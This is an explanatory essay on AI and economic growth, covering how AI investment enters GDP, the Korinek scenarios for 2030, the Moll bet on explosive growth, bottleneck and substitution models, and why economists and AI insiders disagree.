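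Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, and the evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI as mixed. David Mericle, the chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. Total employment is a poor test at the moment because lower immigration reduces how many new jobs the US needs each month to keep unemployment steady. A slow month for hiring may reflect lower immigration rather than AI.

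A better test compares employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with employment in occupations where it can't, among workers of similar age, before and after the tools became good. Even then, employment in the exposed occupations may have fallen for other reasons. Software companies, for example, may hire less when borrowing is expensive. The evidence would be stronger if employment fell most in the firms that had adopted AI most fully.

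These ordinary figures are compatible with very different futures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve, so better AI test scores would do little to settle their dispute.

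### Spending on AI and gains from using it

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. GDP is the total of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, even if it then stands idle.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so the construction adds $4 billion to GDP. Statisticians subtract imports only to remove foreign production that the investment figure includes. Someone who quotes only the investment figure makes AI's contribution to GDP look two and a half times as large as it is.

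EconoTimes cites a report in Business Today that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026. If total growth was close to 2.6 percent, that would be more than half of it. But if the 1.39 points include imports, and imports made up 60 percent of the spending as in the example, the contribution falls to about 0.56 points, or about a fifth of growth. Anyone who quotes such a share should say whether imports were subtracted.

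AI investment's share of growth also depends on the rest of the economy. If the investment contributes one percentage point, that is a third of growth when output grows by 3 percent and all of it when output grows by 1 percent. The share doesn't show how much smaller the economy would be without AI, because some of the builders, electricity and money would have gone into other projects. But the investment figure leaves out some of AI's effect, because rising AI stock prices have made wealthy households richer and encouraged them to spend.

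Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending rises from $300 billion to $500 billion, it adds at most $200 billion to that year's growth in output. If it stays at $500 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth. This is one reason forecasters expect slower growth in 2027, when they think AI spending will rise less quickly. A lasting gain has to come from what people do with the data centres.

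Growth in total factor productivity helps separate the two effects, because it is the output growth left over after counting growth in capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 0.5 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income and labour the other 60. Capital and labour account for 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9 points of the growth, which leaves 1.1 points for productivity. Now suppose a building boom raises capital growth to 6 percent and output growth to 3.5 percent. Capital and labour then account for 2.7 points, so productivity growth falls to 0.8 points even though GDP is growing faster.

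Output per hour wouldn't show whether AI is useful, because it rises whenever each worker has more capital, even if that capital is of little use. Total factor productivity can understate AI's usefulness during a boom, because it counts data centres as capital before they are fully in use. Nordhaus's last test avoids much of this difficulty by looking at industries such as insurance or law, which use a lot of AI but build few data centres. If AI is useful, productivity in those industries should grow faster.

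### Three versions of 2030

Korinek and colleagues work out what the statistics would look like by 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. They first multiply the share of tasks that AI can help with by how widely people use AI on those tasks. Today these figures are about 14 and 10 percent, so AI affects about 1.4 percent of tasks. In the extreme scenario they reach 50 and 60 percent, so AI affects 30 percent of tasks. The scenarios also differ in how much time AI saves on a task and how often it replaces the worker instead of helping.

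| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected by AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
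| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive jobs here are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 percent of American workers. Wages rise in the other jobs because a richer economy still needs builders and electricians, and the model assumes AI doesn't do physical work.

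Modest change would add 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth and leave unemployment about where it was. That extra growth is smaller than the range of Wall Street's forecasts for 2027, so the headline figures could hardly confirm or refute a claim that AI is transforming the economy in this sense.

Substantial change would be easy to see in economic data. Growth would reach 5.4 percent, above the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Labour's share of income would fall by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Fast growth and a falling labour share together would be more informative than growth alone, because an ordinary boom could raise output for a year without shifting so much income from workers to owners of capital.

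We can't tell from today's figures which scenario we are in. All three start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so data from 2028 and 2029 should help tell them apart. Korinek and colleagues say that the quiet labour market fits both a future in which AI matters little and the start of an extreme one. Growth of 2.6 percent in 2026 refutes the claim that the economy is already being transformed, but not the forecast that it will be.

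Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and the median answers gave results close to substantial change. The survey measures the expectations of people who mostly have no special knowledge of the subject.

The model can't produce a singularity. AI speeds up research somewhat in it, but physical tasks hold research back. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robots and some of the feedback between research and automation. Actual outcomes could therefore exceed those in the extreme column, though that column already requires AI use to become, in three and a half years, about six times as widespread across the tasks AI can do.

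### A bet with a date and a data series

In August 2026 Ben Moll, who co-wrote the case against double-digit growth, offered a public bet on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the agreed terms. The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year, measured against its previous peak, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against it.

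The odds are four to one, so the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. Ordinarily, people on that side should think the chance is higher and people on the other side should think it is lower, so 20 percent need not be anyone's actual estimate.

The terms cover most of the ways the two sides could later disagree. The sides use one official data series, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. For example, if output per person fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3 percent but would still be below its old peak. Only human beings count as population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the sides wait for the Bureau's third estimate, and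 later revisions don't reopen the bet.

Two reports of the bet give different stakes but the same growth threshold, deadline and odds. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sides with Moll, reprinted the August terms. In November, EconoTimes reported that Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. The two sets of figures would be consistent if Patel had joined later on the same terms as MacAskill.

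The form of payment could distort the odds. The sides adjust the stakes for inflation but pay no interest, and a fixed sum is worth less to a winner who has already become rich from an AI boom. The economist Bryan Caplan addressed this in an earlier bet with Matthew Barnett by tying the stakes to the American stock market. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent.

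Official data make a bet easy to settle, but they may miss what people care about. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP is a good guide to which countries are better off today but a poor guide to which of two possible futures would be better. He thinks we should often prefer the future in which GDP grew more slowly. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that allows for what official data miss. It is settled on output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan himself is the judge. That may come closer to measuring what people care about, but it works only because Karnofsky trusts Caplan.

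The outcome of Moll's bet doesn't depend on what caused the growth. The American economy grew by more than 15 percent a year during the mobilisation for the Second World War, so the fast-growth side could win through another such effort, without any help from AI. It would probably also win under the extreme scenario for 2030, since Korinek and colleagues' 15.4 percent is a logarithmic rate, equal to about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. If growth were 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, output per person would nearly double, but the fast-growth side would still lose.

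## Whether faster AI progress brings faster economic growth

People who expect explosive growth usually argue that if AI can do most jobs better than people can, the economy should produce far more. Moll and Imas accept the premise and think a capability explosion is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. The dispute is mostly about how fast AI takes over work across the economy and how much the remaining work limits overall output.

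### Machines that do the work of people

Adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns. If machines earn 40 percent of national income, doubling them raises output by about 32 percent in the usual model, and the next doubling costs twice as much for another 32 percent. But if AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can buy more labour as well as more machines, and doubling both doubles output. Saving alone can then keep the economy growing, at the rate

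growth = s·y − d

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, y is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The table uses made-up but plausible figures.

| Kind of capital | Output per dollar (y) | Share saved (s) | Wears out (d) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as productive as today's | 0.33 | 25% | 5% | 3.3% |
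| Cheap, durable AI workers | 1 | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Cheap AI workers on short-lived chips | 1 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| The same, with more saving | 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Full automation would bring fast growth only if AI labour were cheap and durable enough and people kept paying for more of it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that it would be cheap enough if computing cost no more than it does today and AI needed about as much computation as a human brain. The number of AI workers would then grow very fast, because the economy would spend much of its extra income on more of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the running costs are very uncertain, so this part of the case rests on an assumption. How saving would respond is also uncertain. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is 11.7 percent or 2.2 percent depending on that response, according to EconoTimes'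 *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*.

Invention strengthens the case because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. An economy that doubles its machines, workers and researchers should therefore more than double its output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI workers would restore these increasing returns. The same feedback loop is behind von Foerster's population curve, except that the economy would add machines instead of people. Erdil and Besiroglu add that automation could give a large one-off gain in a short time. Tripling output would mean average growth of 11.6 percent a year if it took ten years, but only 3.7 percent if it took thirty.

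Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Their claim is about what could follow from AI that can broadly replace human labour, and it doesn't include a date. Aschenbrenner goes further and says growth could reach 30 percent or more in the decade ahead. Amodei also says "could", but people who quote the two men's figures often drop the word.

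### What cheaper tasks add to output

A simple calculation gives a much smaller number. Suppose AI makes tasks worth 5 percent of GDP 30 percent cheaper. An economy that spent $5 of every $100 on them now spends $3.50, and the $1.50 it saves can produce something else. So

gain in output ≈ share of GDP × cost saving = 5% × 30% = 1.5%

The economy gets this gain once. Spread over ten years, it adds 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, and nothing after that. To add 1.5 points every year, AI would have to make another 5 percent of GDP that much cheaper every year.

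Economists use the same reasoning for whole industries. *parrotrobot's Shortform* describes an economy as "11% bottlenecked" on a sector that makes up 11 percent of GDP. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but different inputs. They expect AI to add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

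The formula also holds only for small changes, because it assumes that people keep spending the same share of their money on the tasks. When something becomes a thousand times cheaper, its share can shrink to almost nothing or grow to fill most of the economy. Which happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between these tasks and everything else. If the tasks start with a share a of spending and their cost falls to a fraction c of its old level, output becomes

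(a·c^(1 − σ) + 1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what it was, or c^(−a) if σ is exactly 1. This assumes that the freed workers and machines find other work. The table starts from 5 percent of GDP each time.

| Fall in cost | Simple rule | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1.5% | +1.5% | +1.7% | +1.8% | +2.1% |
| 90% | +4.5% | +4.7% | +7.2% | +12% | +45% |
| 99.9% | +5.0% | +5.3% | +10% | +41% | about 51 times as much |
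| 100% | +5.0% | +5.3% | +11% | no limit | no limit |

If the tasks become 30 percent cheaper, the choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution, hardly matters. If they become 99.9 percent cheaper, it determines whether the economy has a mild boom or is transformed. With σ at 0.5, the tasks' share of spending drops from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, and everything else limits growth. With σ at 2, people replace other goods with the cheap ones until those take up 98 percent of spending. A high σ is much easier to believe for two brands of the same product than for broad needs, since no amount of free legal advice replaces a house.

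### Tasks that hold back the whole

The economist William Baumol observed that work and spending shift towards whatever machines fail to improve. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this idea to AI. It describes conditions under which an economy grows steadily, with capital's share of income well below 100 percent, even when machines do nearly everything. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, but explosive growth remains possible in the model if AI fully automates both production and invention.

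Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to estimate how automation affects economic growth using American data. In their model every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output. Automating a task brings little gain at first, because firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster at the task level. If a task costs $100 with either a worker or a machine at the switch, and the machine's cost then falls by 3 percent a year, the task would cost about $54 after twenty years.

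Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This is evidence from real industries, but Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that it depends on their assumption that firms automate the tasks where labour is unusually expensive. It also depends on when each task was automated, which they dated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

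Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on which past pattern AI follows. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. These figures come from a March 2026 draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that they may change; they issued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones called AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era in a journal article that summer, but still expected it to have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

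The assumption that σ is below 1 has some support. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Alwyn Young's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. But they note that in their model this elasticity differs from the one between tasks once firms can automate more, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about σ.

Even a low σ doesn't by itself keep growth slow. Suppose machines make tasks worth 60 percent of GDP effectively free, with σ at 0.5. Output can then rise 6.25-fold, by Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling on partly automated research. That is growth of 13 percent a year if the rise takes 15 years, and 3.7 percent if it takes 50. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti largely about this timing. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, while Bayesian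 Investor expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that figures from past automation may not apply to AI, and that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out AI that improves itself. In the model, automation does produce ideas that lead to more automation, but this loop runs through the whole economy and is much slower than the loops that AI laboratories hope for.

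Epoch AI's own model gives far faster growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, though it exceeds 30 percent only once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI was surprised by how easily the model produced such growth. The result comes from a simulation with default settings, and σ matters here too. If σ were 0.5, free machines in 30 percent of tasks could at most double output, which would allow about four years of 20 percent growth unless automation kept spreading.

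Feedback between industries could also let an industry sustain an acceleration that it couldn't sustain alone. Jones and Tonetti credit Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, among others, with showing how explosive growth might come from automating both production and invention. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to another 0.6 percent in software, then 0.36 percent, and so on. The improvements fade after adding up to about 2.5 percent. Suppose the same is true of chips, but now let each 1 percent improvement in either industry also bring 0.5 percent in the other. Each round of improvement is then 1.1 times as large as the last, so growth accelerates. If the effect on the other industry is only 0.3 percent, each round is 0.9 times as large as the last, and the improvements fade again. A study of software alone could therefore miss an explosion. But the effects between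 industries are hard to measure, and every round that passes through chips has to wait for factories.

### From a capability explosion to 4 or 5 percent

Moll and Imas begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent, which over 30 years would make people a hundred times as rich. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires 6.1 percent in each of the remaining ten. This is a good check on careless claims about double-digit growth, but people's sense of what is plausible comes from a lifetime of slow growth, so that sense is weak evidence against a forecast that slow growth will end.

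They grant that a textbook growth model can easily produce explosive growth, and that the economy could in theory double every year. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold for this to happen in practice.

AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and earlier technologies spread slowly because firms had to reorganise around them. Imas himself has described how this could happen faster. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, he and his co-authors distinguish AI that is good at separate tasks, which would change wages and prices gradually, from AI agents that can coordinate their work inside a firm. They argue that employment and market concentration could change abruptly once agents cross a threshold in coordination.

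People would also have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Suppose automated goods make up 40 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total growth is 12.6 percent. If automated goods become so cheap that their share falls to 10 percent, total growth is 3.9 percent, even though the machines are improving just as fast. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that people want from other people. Imas's *What will be scarce?* uses farming as the precedent, because machines there helped move 40 percent of American workers into factories and offices. This is evidence that work moves away from what machines make cheap, but it doesn't show how much people will pay for a human waiter or teacher when a machine does the job as well.

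In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human-made goods could in principle keep most income going to workers. He doubts that it will, partly because many other goods will stay scarce too. Spending on those goods would lower workers' share of income without making explosive growth more likely, since spending on scarce land would hold growth down just as spending on live concerts would.

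Firms also have to expect buyers for the extra output before they invest. If wages fall and the owners of AI save most of their gains, sales could disappoint. In the earlier table, more saving raised growth only because all of it went into new machines. Economists usually treat weak demand as a short-run problem that public spending or lower interest rates can fix, so it seems more likely to delay a growth explosion than to prevent one.

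Moll and Imas's list also includes cyber incidents caused by AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July shows that such incidents happen, but not that they can hold back a national economy. An attack that destroyed 3 percent of output would cut growth by about three points in one year. Attacks would have to recur, or make firms afraid to use AI, to keep growth in single digits for a decade.

The last assumption is that automated research makes technology advance explosively. According to EconoTimes, Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the work that needs no physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics. It could rise three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where experiments take time. These are large but one-off increases in research output. Because ideas get harder to find, progress would surge and then slow unless research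 capacity kept multiplying.

The five assumptions are probably not all necessary. In the earlier table, cheap, durable AI workers gave 20 percent growth without any technological progress. If one assumption holds, others are also more likely to hold, since AI good enough to run a firm would probably be good at research too. Moll and Imas have stronger grounds for doubting double-digit growth than for expecting 4 to 5 percent, which they offer as a reasonable baseline and explicitly not as a forecast.

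### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

Unlike Moll and Imas, Hanson doubts that AI's gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to most other jobs. In a November 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he compares AI development to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. Its best students might learn other difficult jobs well, but the country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, because there is little demand for it.

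Hanson's argument depends on why clever people learn quickly. They might have a few general tricks for learning, in which case an AI that found those tricks could soon master any job. Or they might have better brain hardware, which lets them absorb the same huge store of human know-how more reliably. Hanson thinks the hardware explanation is more likely. If he is right, an AI would need separate development for each kind of work, and it would progress fastest where a computer can check the answer.

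If he is right, the cost-share calculation applies fully. For example, if coding and mathematics made up 2 percent of GDP and σ were 0.5, making them free would produce a one-time increase in output of about 4 percent.

Hanson argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. But that prediction depends on demand. If each programmer produces twice as much code and the price of code halves, total spending on programmers rises only if customers buy more than twice as much code. Flat total pay could mean that AI has raised productivity a great deal but customers don't want much more code. That would still support his wider point that coding skill is worth less to the economy than it seems from inside a software company.

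### Economists and AI insiders

Tom Cunningham has collected growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035. In Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he divides the forecasters into two groups, with few forecasts in between. Almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while AI insiders expect much more, sometimes as much as 30. A participant in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* predicted that economists would consider 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high and AI people would consider it insanely low.

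In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 skilled forecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median forecaster said 5 percent and the median expert said 25. The two groups then tried to persuade each other. The institute shared their arguments and paid participants partly for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case well enough to satisfy that side, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

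The Asterisk article, by a sceptic about explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people sensibly stay close to their initial beliefs. Jones and Tonetti's models support this, since the same equations can give growth of 2.5 percent or infinity. Moll and Imas suggest instead that insiders generalise from their own surroundings or are won over by elegant mathematics. These explanations aren't evidence about growth, though they may be true of some people, and insiders could just as easily accuse economists of generalising from the past.

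The gap also shows in the survey by Karger and colleagues. In Klement's reading of the results, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI specialists expected growth of more than 4 percent a year even if AI progresses rapidly. Klement calls the expected impact moderate at best, while Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, calls the gains substantial. "Substantial" is the better word, because by Moll and Imas's arithmetic, growth of 4 percent a year would double the economy in about 18 years.

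AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful than Asterisk. It traces the range of forecasts to assumptions whose predictions people can already test, and several of the disagreements above rest on such assumptions.

| Question | What the answers rest on now | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How cheap does AI labour become? | Assumed running costs | The yearly cost of the same finished work, including checking and new chips |
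| Can other goods replace what stays scarce? | Past estimates, mostly for capital and labour | Whether spending on a task rises or falls after AI cuts its price |
| How fast does automation spread? | The history of earlier technologies | The share of tasks that firms hand over completely each year |
| Does skill at coding carry over? | Theories of intelligence and a few comparisons | Gains between models in jobs where no program can mark the work |
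| Will people save enough to pay for the machines? | Assumed behaviour | Investment as a share of output when returns to capital rise |

No data available soon can show what happens when almost all work is automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, an economy where machines do 99 percent of tasks can produce at most 10,000 times what people could produce alone, but if machines do every task, there is no such limit. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear, and measurements taken while AI does a third of the work can't show whether the last 1 percent of tasks will ever be automated.
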